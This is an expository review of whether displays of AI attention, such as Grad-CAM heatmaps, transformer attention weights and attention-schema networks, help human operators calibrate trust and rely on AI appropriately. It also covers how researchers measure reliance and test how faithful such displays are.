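# Displays of AI Attention and Human Trust: Do They Help Operators Rely on AI Appropriately?

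## Trust, reliance and how they are measured

An attention display shows a person what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is attending to, for example with a coloured overlay on an image, a highlighted passage in a document, or the turn of a robot's head. Designers hope these displays will help people judge when to follow the system and when to overrule it. Whether they do depends on the people as much as on the software. Much of the vocabulary for studying this question comes from older research on how pilots and plant operators use automation.

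*Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) studies reliance on explainable AI (XAI) in a simple task. A photograph of a face appears on a screen for five seconds. The AI then classifies the face as awake or drowsy and shows a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph estimated to have mattered most to its answer. The participant clicks to accept or reject the answer. Each participant judges 50 photographs and, after every ten, rates how well words such as "reliable" and "competent" fit the AI. The clicks record what people did with the AI and the ratings record what they thought of it, and a display can change one without changing the other.

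The researchers described their heatmaps as showing "AI attention", a term with at least three meanings in this field. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, attention weights are numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next processing step. A heatmap estimates which parts of the input mattered to the output, so it can misrepresent the network it came from. Heatmaps don't require attention weights. The drowsiness detector was a convolutional network, an older design for images that has none, and the researchers produced its heatmaps with a separate technique called Grad-CAM. The third meaning is attentive behaviour. A robot that turns towards a speaker appears to notice that person, even if its software isn't using the camera's images.

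### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of trust between people and its extension to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting a system's advice or handing it a task. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because circumstances can interfere as the attitude leads to an intention and then to an action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not engage it because there is no time, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust a system but use it because the workload is too high to manage without it.

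Researchers use "trust" and "reliance" differently, which makes the literature harder to read. Maehigashi and colleagues use "reliance" only for delegating a task and call accepting an answer "compliance", while most studies of AI advice use "reliance" for both. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that some researchers also call behaviour "demonstrated trust". A reported gain in trust may therefore refer to higher trust ratings or to a change in behaviour.

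People rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its correct output and reject its wrong output. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

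Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. (Researchers also use the word for an AI's stated confidence, which is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time.) Even a person with calibrated trust, who knows quite accurately that an AI is right four times in five, may have no idea which answers are wrong. Lee and See therefore add specificity, meaning that trust should follow the capability of a particular part of the system at a particular moment. They also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: how well the system performs, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers made it. An attention display supplies information about process, which is useful if it lets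 people adjust their trust to the individual case.

Without such information, people have to learn from outcomes, which often arrive late or never. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a model that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Those who received no feedback followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

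People can rely on algorithms too little or too much. Algorithm aversion, a term from 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, is the tendency to avoid an algorithm that outperforms people, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Other experiments have found an excessive preference for algorithmic advice, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation. A low acceptance rate is evidence of aversion only if the algorithm is better than the person. In a preliminary experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, people classified images more accurately than the AI in every condition, so a participant who often rejected its answers may have been right to do so.

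### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

There is little evidence that ratings of trust predict behaviour even roughly, as they should if trust guides reliance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

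People also follow advice that they have good reason to distrust. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had just learned four times in a row that their adviser was wrong, yet it still persuaded them in 61% of the final conversations. Those conversations covered the questions participants felt least sure about, which probably explains much of the effect. When the researchers instead used questions on which people were confident and correct, the figure dropped to 21%. Some of the reliance that might be attributed to trust therefore came from low self-confidence.

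A correlation between trust and reliance can also mislead when it pools participants from different conditions. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation (r = 0.425) between trust in the AI and agreement with its advice across all participants. Within each of the three explanation conditions, however, the correlation was negative, significantly so in two of them. The overall positive correlation must come from differences between the conditions, so it does not show that people who trust the AI more follow it more than others who see the same display. In the drowsiness task, higher cognitive trust, the part of trust that concerns competence and reliability, was also associated with less delegation and less acceptance. Maehigashi and colleagues suspect that their instructions were the reason. The instructions described the AI as learning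 from participants' answers, so people who thought well of it may have wanted to teach it.

A single trust rating for a whole system cannot show whether people rely on it appropriately, because appropriate reliance means treating right and wrong answers differently. Even if a better questionnaire produced ratings that tracked acceptance perfectly, a higher rating would mean that people accepted more answers without showing whether those additional answers were right. This matters particularly for explanations, because they can raise trust without helping people judge the answers. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites studies in which explanations raised trust at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information. Ratings are still useful for other purposes, such as predicting whether people will want to use a system.

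### Measuring reliance from behaviour

Two acceptance rates are the minimum. One is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and the other is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The gap between them shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who accepts 70% of everything, regardless of quality, has a gap of zero.

In a hypothetical example, each decision has two options, so rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases.

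| | No display | With display | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) | 80 (100%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) | 20 (100%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 25 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 76 | 80 |

Without a display, the user makes 60 correct decisions by accepting right answers and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. With the display, the user gains 12 correct decisions by accepting more right answers and loses 6 by accepting more wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 70 to 76, and trust as measured by a questionnaire might well rise too. Yet the user has become worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and would have made more correct decisions in either case by accepting every answer.

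The gain in accuracy is real, but it depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy, H the acceptance rate for right answers and F the acceptance rate for wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). With the rates in the table, the display helps only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If the same users faced harder cases, on which the AI was right half the time, their accuracy would be 62.5% without the display and 55% with it. If a display instead improved discrimination, so that users accepted 72 right answers and only 4 wrong ones, they would decide 88 of the original 100 cases correctly, more than the AI manages alone.

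Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, formalises this separation. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) treat accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. From the two rates they compute a measure of discrimination, d′, and a measure of bias, c, which is negative when people lean towards accepting advice whatever its quality. In the invented example, the standard formulas give a fall in d′ from about 0.67 to 0.44 and a fall in c from about −0.34 to −1.06, so the display's effect was almost entirely to make the user more willing to accept advice.

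In one dataset on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, barely better than chance. Those people would have done better just by taking more of the AI's advice. To see what the person contributes, researchers compare the accuracy of human and AI together with the accuracy of each alone. Beating the better of the two, which the literature calls complementary performance, is harder than beating the unaided human. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combinations of human and AI did worse on average than the better of the two.

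The pattern in the table also appears in experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants could see whether the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement gave no indication of whether the AI was right. Seeing agreement still raised acceptance of the AI's advice, while seeing disagreement had no effect. This cue was not an attention display, but it also showed part of how the system had reached its answer. People's behaviour may also change while overall accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares designs that led to similar accuracy and finds that those offering a recommendation lowered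 the amount of evidence that people, including experts, required.

More information about a system does not always have this effect. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that the National Academies describe, adding an agent's reasoning to the display increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Both figures are needed to show that participants became better at telling good advice from bad.

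The two acceptance rates count answers the person would have given anyway, and someone who agrees with the AI from the start has not necessarily relied on it. Most recent experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and allow a revision; 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. The informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice conflict. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their own answer. Simpler counts of how often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, ignore whether the answer was correct.

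Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the first of these figures was 34% and the second was 80%. People mostly kept their first answers, and so missed much of the correct advice. They switched only somewhat more often when switching was right (34%) than when it was wrong (20%). Overall, explanations, including heatmaps, did not clearly improve people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The procedure may account for some of the reluctance to switch, since committing to an answer could make people slower to give it up. An operator who sees the AI's answer and heatmap before recording any answer, as in the drowsiness task, has made no such commitment, but researchers then can't tell which of the accepted answers the operator would have reached alone.

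## The argument that visible attention makes an AI easier to trust

People already read one another's attention. For example, a pedestrian about to cross the road checks whether the driver is looking. If an AI's attention were as easy to read as a driver's, people might find the AI easier to understand and trust.

1. Attention shapes behaviour. An agent acts on what it attends to and seldom on what it ignores.
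2. People predict one another partly by reading attention.
3. An AI whose attention people can read is therefore easier to predict.
4. Predictability lowers the barrier to trust.
5. The resulting trust tracks competence, so people rely on the AI more where it deserves it.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2019), in *Attributing Awareness to Others*, argues that attention governs behaviour and that people use it to predict each other. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the idea to machines. They found that when they trained neural networks to predict their own attention, other networks could read that attention more easily. Lee and See had already listed predictability among the aspects of a system's performance that inform trust.

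None of these works makes the whole argument, and none claims that the trust an AI gains by making its attention readable matches its competence. A designer needs that to be true if the goal is for operators to rely on the AI appropriately, and not just to accept it more.

### How people read one another's attention

Graziano explains the value of reading attention with a thought experiment. A man walks into a small room that contains a doughnut on a brightly lit table, a puddle on the floor and a phone on a dim shelf. A machine has to predict what he will do from moment to moment. Graziano gives the machine a head start: it already knows the man's beliefs, desires and goals, and so the probability that he will take each possible action while he is in the room. This isn't enough, because the man is very unlikely to act on something at a moment when he is not attending to it. The machine must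 also estimate C, his attention to an object on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply:

P(action) = C × P(prior)

If the prior probability that he eats the doughnut is 30%, the prediction is 15% when C is 0.5. The prediction drops towards zero when the phone rings and draws his attention away.

The machine cannot observe C, so it has to estimate it from cues such as the man's gaze, how much an object stands out and what else competes for his attention. Gaze is an imperfect cue, since he may stare at the doughnut while thinking about tomorrow. Graziano adds that a machine that modeled only attention would fail completely, because it would have no information about what the man wants. Similarly, a heatmap offers something like C, but the operator still needs to know what the system tends to do with the things it attends to.

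Experiments suggest that people have a mental model of attention. Farrell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ziman and others in which people watched a spotlight move around a picture. Sometimes the spotlight followed a person's recorded eye movements, and sometimes it visited the same places in random order. People could tell the two apart better than chance without any feedback, so they must already have known something about how human attention moves. In another experiment, by Graziano and colleagues, participants estimated how far a paper tube could tilt before it fell, while a face in the picture looked at it. Their estimates shifted by about half a degree, as if the gaze were gently pushing the tube. The effect disappeared when the face wore a blindfold.

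People begin to follow each other's gaze in early infancy. Great apes do too, though in several experiments they relied more on head direction than on the eyes. Joint attention goes further than gaze following. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define it as a shared and mutually recognised focus on the same object or event. For example, two people carrying a table who both glance at a doorstep, and notice each other doing so, can adjust their steps without speaking.

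According to the cooperative eye hypothesis, which Tomasello and colleagues named in 2007, the white of the human eye evolved because it shows others where a person is looking and so helps people cooperate. On this view, other primates have darker eyes that conceal their gaze from competitors. The hypothesis drew on a survey of 88 primate species, in which only humans were classed as having conspicuous eyes, and on experiments in which eye movements influenced human infants much more than great apes.

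Perea-García, Teuben and Caspar (2025), in *Look past the cooperative eye hypothesis*, argue that the evidence no longer supports the cooperative eye hypothesis. Some monkeys, including the golden langur, have eyes as bright as some human eyes. Human eyes also vary more than the hypothesis assumes, and visible brown pigment in the white of the eye is common in darker-skinned populations. Dark eyes don't hide gaze very well either. People can judge where a chimpanzee is looking from at least ten metres away. When experimenters darkened the whites of human eyes in photographs, viewers took a fraction of a second longer to judge the direction of gaze but were about as accurate.

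Defenders of the hypothesis have since narrowed it to poor viewing conditions. In *Experimental evidence that uniformly white sclera enhances the visibility of eye-gaze direction* (2022), Kano and colleagues had people and chimpanzees judge gaze from images on a screen. Both were more accurate with white eyes, especially when the images were dim or small. Perea García, Kano and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a live test, reported in *Gaze in context*. They seated 20 observers opposite a woman who wore black contact lenses in one session and none in the other. Over 4,800 trials, the observers judged which point on a grid behind them she was looking at. Neither kind of eye was better overall. Observers were more accurate with dark eyes in dim light and at close range, but white eyes gave the best results at a distance in bright light.

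The argument about AI does not depend on this dispute, since people follow gaze regardless of why their eyes have whites. But even a cue people have used all their lives works better or worse depending on how they see it.

### Attention schema theory

Graziano's (2017) theory of how people model attention, set out in *The Attention Schema Theory*, suggests a way to make machines more readable. It starts from the body schema, the brain's running model of the body's shape and position, which helps the brain control an arm without representing every tendon and muscle fibre. Graziano proposes that the brain builds a similar model of its own attention, which he calls an attention schema. This model describes roughly what attention does, where it is now and where it is likely to go, but leaves out neurons and synapses.

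Graziano suggests two uses for the brain's model of its own attention. The first is controlling attention, following the engineering principle that a good controller contains a model of what it controls. In some experiments that fit this idea, people could direct attention to a stimulus they were not aware of, but their attention was less stable than when they were aware of it. The second use is social, because the brain could apply the same machinery to other people's attention. Brain imaging suggests that some of the same areas, around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, are involved in both, though Graziano cautions that this region is still poorly understood.

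The theory is best known as an account of consciousness. Graziano argues that people claim to have subjective experience because the schema, which leaves out many details, describes attention that way. The argument about trust doesn't depend on this claim, since engineers can give a network a model of its own attention without settling whether anything is conscious.

Graziano wants engineers to build attention schemas into machines, but his main reason in the 2017 paper is that machines should understand people. Without the capacity to attribute awareness to others, he writes, "our computers are sociopaths". Attention displays instead require machines that people can read, and the case for such machines rests mostly on later experiments with neural networks.

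### Networks that model their own attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, built the design that Farrell and colleagues later adapted. They gave an agent with transformer-style attention a schema, a small recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next. The schema predicts the output of the agent's attention, and training penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the actual output. It also changes that attention by producing a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the attention scores, switching some of them off.

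The researchers compared this design with four others: attention with no internal model, and attention with a model placed before it, after it, or alongside it. Teams of agents learned by trial and error to keep away from ghosts in one game and to clean a maze in another. The attention schema did best in both games, but the researchers describe the results as preliminary and the advantage as marginal. A schema can also serve purposes other than cooperation. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes one that helps a transformer cope with noisy and misleading inputs.

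Farrell and colleagues, in a paper they revised in August 2025, directly tested whether a schema makes a network's attention easier to read. They trained networks to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also had to predict their own attention, with 95% of the training weight on sorting and 5% on prediction. The researchers then recorded the attention scores of all these networks, which they called senders, on 730 test photographs, and made a scrambled copy of each record by shuffling the scores.

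Other networks, the receivers, had to tell real records from scrambled ones. They had already learned to sort a different set of photographs, again with or without a schema. The researchers froze all but the final layers, trained those on 1,314 labelled records, and tested each receiver on 146 new records, where guessing would average 50% accuracy. The table shows mean accuracy over 27 runs.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
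|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the sender a schema improved accuracy more than giving the receiver one. A schema in the sender raised accuracy by 18 points when the receiver had none and by 26 points when the receiver had one. A schema in the receiver added 10 points when the sender also had one, but only 2 when it did not. This is encouraging for the argument, because designers can change an AI but not its users' brains.

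Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema's benefit is specific to judging attention. Networks with a schema sorted photographs about as well as those without. In a second experiment, the researchers retrained both kinds on a new set of photographs and found no significant difference. They warn that null results should be interpreted with caution.

Part of the sender's effect may have a simpler explanation. The researchers recorded the schema networks' attention after the mask had switched some scores off, so those records contained more zeros than the others. If the zeros fell in regular places, shuffling would be easy to detect, whether or not the network had learned anything about itself. Testing senders with a mask but no training in self-prediction would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include any.

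The third experiment tested cooperation. Two networks coloured in the same photograph over many turns, each choosing its pixels without knowing the other's choices for that turn. They shared a reward, R = 0.5n / (1 + 1.7m), where n is the number of newly coloured pixels and m is the number that both networks chose. Twenty new pixels with no overlap earn 10 points, and a single overlapping pixel cuts this to 3.7. A network therefore does well if it can predict which pixels its partner will colour.

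Teams in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04 during training, compared with 1.91 for mixed teams and 1.76 for teams with no schema. The average overlap per image was 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels respectively, so the improvement in coordination was fairly small. In the mixed teams, the network with the schema came to choose few pixels per turn, while its partner chose more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made that network more predictable, which allowed its partner to paint more without collisions. But a network that paints very little is also easy to avoid because it takes up less room.

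Why might learning to predict oneself make one easier for others to predict? Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, point out that a network can reduce its errors in two ways. It can get better at predicting itself, or it can become simpler and so easier to predict. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews, and had them predict some of their own internal activations at the same time. The total training loss was

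L = w<sub>c</sub>L<sub>c</sub> + w<sub>s</sub>L<sub>s</sub>

where L<sub>c</sub> is the error on the classification task, L<sub>s</sub> is the error in self-prediction and the two weights set their relative importance. Networks with the extra task ended up simpler on two measures. The weights in their final layer were less spread out, and they had a lower real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. In the digit task, a larger w<sub>s</sub> generally made the networks simpler still. It did not make them more accurate, and the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly when w<sub>s</sub> was too large.

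These networks predicted their activations in general rather than their attention. They worked alone, and no other network tried to predict them, so it is an inference that their simplicity would make them easier for others to predict. The researchers' Alignment Forum post, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, says only that agents that model themselves "may" become easier for others to predict, and suggests exploring this as an approach to AI alignment.

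The claim has become stronger as others have repeated it. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, credit Premakumar and colleagues with showing that models with an attention schema predict others better and become more predictable to them, but that study tested neither effect. They also cite four other studies as evidence that attention schemas consistently improve cooperation, though according to Farrell and colleagues, two of the four looked only at how an agent controls its own attention. In their position paper, Normandale and colleagues mainly propose a test for consciousness in AI based on attention self-modelling. They also suggest that larger versions of these designs might offer "empathy by design", but they don't predict whether people would trust such systems.

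### From readable networks to human trust

In all of these experiments the readers were neural networks, and those that judged attention had a lot of practice. Farrell and colleagues' receivers went through their labelled records 800 times. The people in the spotlight study needed no training, but they were judging human attention, which they had watched all their lives. They might have no intuition for a transformer's attention, which in this experiment was a 257-by-257 grid of numbers for each of three sets of scores. Nobody in these studies showed the records to a person or measured a person's trust.

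In the colouring experiment, each network could see which pixels its partner had already painted, but no display showed it what the partner was attending to. If the schema helped, it did so by making behaviour more regular, and a designer could get that benefit without showing users anything.

Benintendi and colleagues showed agents each other's attention, and their results suggest that visibility alone is not enough. In their simplest game, two agents must pick the same card out of five without communicating. Agents that train together can settle on a private convention, such as always picking green, which is useless with a partner from a different training run. The researchers prevented this by shuffling colours and positions during training. They also gave each agent a map of its partner's attention and trained it to attend to the cards its partner would attend to next. Agents from different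 training runs then chose the same card 82% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

When the researchers removed the part of the training that tied attention to the cards, performance fell to chance, even though the agents could still see each other's attention. Agents trained with an earlier method, which rewarded them for attending to the same places, scored perfectly with their training partners but only at chance with agents they had not trained with. A human operator has not trained with the system either, so attention that its training partners can interpret may mean nothing to the operator. Benintendi and colleagues say that the use of visible attention with people remains an open question.

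Even if people could read the signal, most of these tasks differ from taking advice. In the card game no card is correct, and the agents succeed if they match. In the colouring task they succeed largely by staying out of each other's way. The agents in both tasks need to know little more than what their partner will do. An operator who receives a diagnosis or a classification from an AI also needs to know whether it is true, and a highly predictable AI can still be wrong. Predictability therefore supports trust only when the behaviour it reveals is good. For example, someone who can foresee that a drowsiness detector will fail on faces with glasses should trust it less on those faces.

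Making an AI more predictable does not ensure that people's trust in it will match its competence. Farrell and colleagues' schema networks were much more readable than the ordinary ones but no better at sorting photographs. If readability had led people to trust the schema networks more, they would have done so without the networks being any more competent. The experiment also did not test whether attention helps in judging individual answers. The receivers learned to tell real attention from scrambled attention, and the real records included those for any photographs the sender sorted wrongly. An operator needs to tell the attention that accompanies right answers from the attention that accompanies wrong ones, which is a different and possibly much harder task.

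Defenders can best reply that readable attention helps people learn when to trust a system, even if it doesn't produce well-placed trust by itself. A system that behaves in regular patterns probably also fails in regular patterns, which are easier to learn. An operator who has seen a detector make several errors while attending to a pair of glasses can watch for an error the next time it does so. Reliance would then improve even if overall trust did not rise. This reply is plausible and fits the finding that self-prediction makes networks simpler, although none of these studies measured whether the errors also became more regular. It also assumes that operators get the kind of feedback that helped participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment tell a right model from a wrong one.

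A defender can argue that the display helps even operators who get no feedback, if they know the subject well. A person who knows that drowsiness shows in the eyelids can object when the AI attends to the wallpaper, even on the first case and without being told the right answer. The display would then be evidence about a particular decision, and Lee and See thought trust should be specific in this way. For this to work, the system must attend to different things when it is wrong than when it is right, and the operator must notice the difference. The display must also show what the model actually used, which a heatmap may not.

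## How displays of AI attention are made and whether they reflect the model

An operator who objects when a display shows a drowsiness detector attending to the wallpaper assumes that the wallpaper affected the detector's answer. Whether that assumption is safe depends partly on how the display is made. One common kind of display is based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes, and another is based on the model's attention weights.

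### Grad-CAM

The drowsiness detector's heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). A convolutional network passes a photograph through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing where in the photograph the filter responded and how strongly. Grad-CAM normally uses the last of these layers, where filters tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and the feature maps still show where those things are.

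The method explains one class at a time, such as "drowsy". It takes the network's score for that class, y, and computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map. This is the amount by which the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives that map a single weight:

α<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂y/∂A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

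Here A<sup>k</sup> is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

Heatmap = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup>)

Suppose a drowsiness detector has only two feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to drooping eyelids. Its four gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second responds to a smile, which counts against drowsiness, and its gradients average −0.3.

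| Part of the face | Eyelid map | Smile map | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Right eye | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Left of mouth | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Right of mouth | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The operator sees a bright left eye, a fainter right eye and nothing at the mouth, although the smile lowered the score for "drowsy". Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and because without this step the heatmaps sometimes marked more than the intended class. Dropping them also hides evidence against the answer. Averaging hides differences within a map, because it gave the first and last cells of the eyelid map the same weight even though the score was four times as sensitive to the first.

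Heatmaps are coarse, though their smooth colours suggest more precision than the method has. In VGG-16, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14 cells, so the software enlarges a grid of 196 values to cover the whole photograph.

A heatmap also depends on which class it is made to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The heatmap for "red" marked the lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" marked the cap. An operator who sees only the heatmap for the network's top answer doesn't learn what supported the second-ranked answer.

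### Attention weights in a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup>/√d<sub>k</sub>)V

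The network compares one token's query with every token's key by multiplying them, which gives each pair a score. It divides the scores by the square root of d<sub>k</sub>, the number of entries in each key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the eyelids, the glasses and the wallpaper become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network adds up the tokens' values in these proportions and passes the result on.

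These weights are what most people mean by a transformer's attention. A transformer produces many grids of them, so a designer who wants to show an operator one picture has to choose a grid or merge them. The original transformer had six layers in the part that reads the input, and each layer had eight sets of attention weights, called heads. A single sentence therefore produces 48 grids in that part alone.

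Merging heads loses the differences between them. If one head puts 90% of its weight on the eyelids and 10% on the glasses, and another does the reverse, the average is 50% on each, the same as if both heads had split their weight evenly. Vaswani and colleagues gave the transformer several heads because averaging within a single head blurs information from different positions. They also noticed that individual heads learned different tasks, some apparently related to grammar.

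Attention also differs between layers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, found that attention moved from the text to the image over successive layers, and that the deep layers focused on small regions containing the evidence. Averaging over all layers would make those regions stand out less. Layers also mix information between positions. After the first layer, the numbers stored at the position of the word "not" already include information from the words around it, so a large weight on that position does not necessarily reflect attention to the word itself.

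A picture of the weights also leaves out the values they multiply. A weight of 0.6 on a value of size 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on a value of size 10. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists corrections for this and other problems with raw weights, but the designer has to choose which corrections to apply, and different choices give different pictures.

Some researchers simplify the model to make its attention easier to inspect. Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023), in *Emergent Communication with Attention*, gave their agents a single attention head for this reason. The agents described pairs of clothing items to each other in an invented code, and most of their attention maps focused on one item per symbol, though some were diffuse. Designers of large commercial models are unlikely to give up multiple heads for a clearer display.

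### What faithfulness means and how researchers test it

A display is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for this. Agreement requires that the importance scores predict the effect of changing the input. Validity requires that the model's training has prepared it for inputs changed in that way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is about explanations that language models write of their own answers. It defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, which is closer to what an operator needs. For instance, an operator who sees a heatmap centred on a driver's glasses should be able to predict that the answer may change when the glasses come off.

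Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* (2021) notes. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could read it. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph, produces readable pictures that contain no information about any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that an edge detector's output looks strikingly like some published heatmaps.

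That resemblance led Adebayo and colleagues to test whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap must change. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which draws fine detail, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the results of the other two methods, stayed almost the same. Two other methods' heatmaps still showed a recognisable bird after many layers had been randomised, even though the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original.

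In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and an observer could easily mistake this for sensible behaviour.

These tests can rule out a method but cannot show that it is faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A heatmap that changes with the weights depends on the network in some way, but it may still mark the wrong parts of the image.

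Deletion tests check whether the regions a heatmap marks as important affect the model's answer. A researcher covers the region marked as most important, runs the model again and sees whether the answer changes more than it does after covering a random region of the same size. This is close to what an operator wants to know, but the result can mislead in two ways. A photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is missing, which is why the validity condition is needed. The test can also miss evidence that the model used if other parts of the image provide the same information. For example, if both eyelids droop, covering one may change nothing, although the model used both.

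The choice of questions also matters. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens barely lowered vision-language models' scores on a widely used benchmark. Even a perfect heatmap could appear to fail on such a benchmark.

A third approach compares methods with one another. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how much the class score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that their methods were more faithful than existing ones, which may be true, but a correlation of about 0.25 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Guided Grad-CAM, which had the highest correlation, later failed the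 weight test, so no single test is enough to certify a display. A method could match occlusion moderately well while depending very little on what the network has learned, because outlines tend to lie on objects and covering objects tends to change the score.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights were already a popular way to explain the output of language-processing networks when Jain and Wallace argued, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), that the weights mostly do not explain it. They tested networks that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Most of the experiments used a recurrent network that read each text in both directions, with an attention layer on top.

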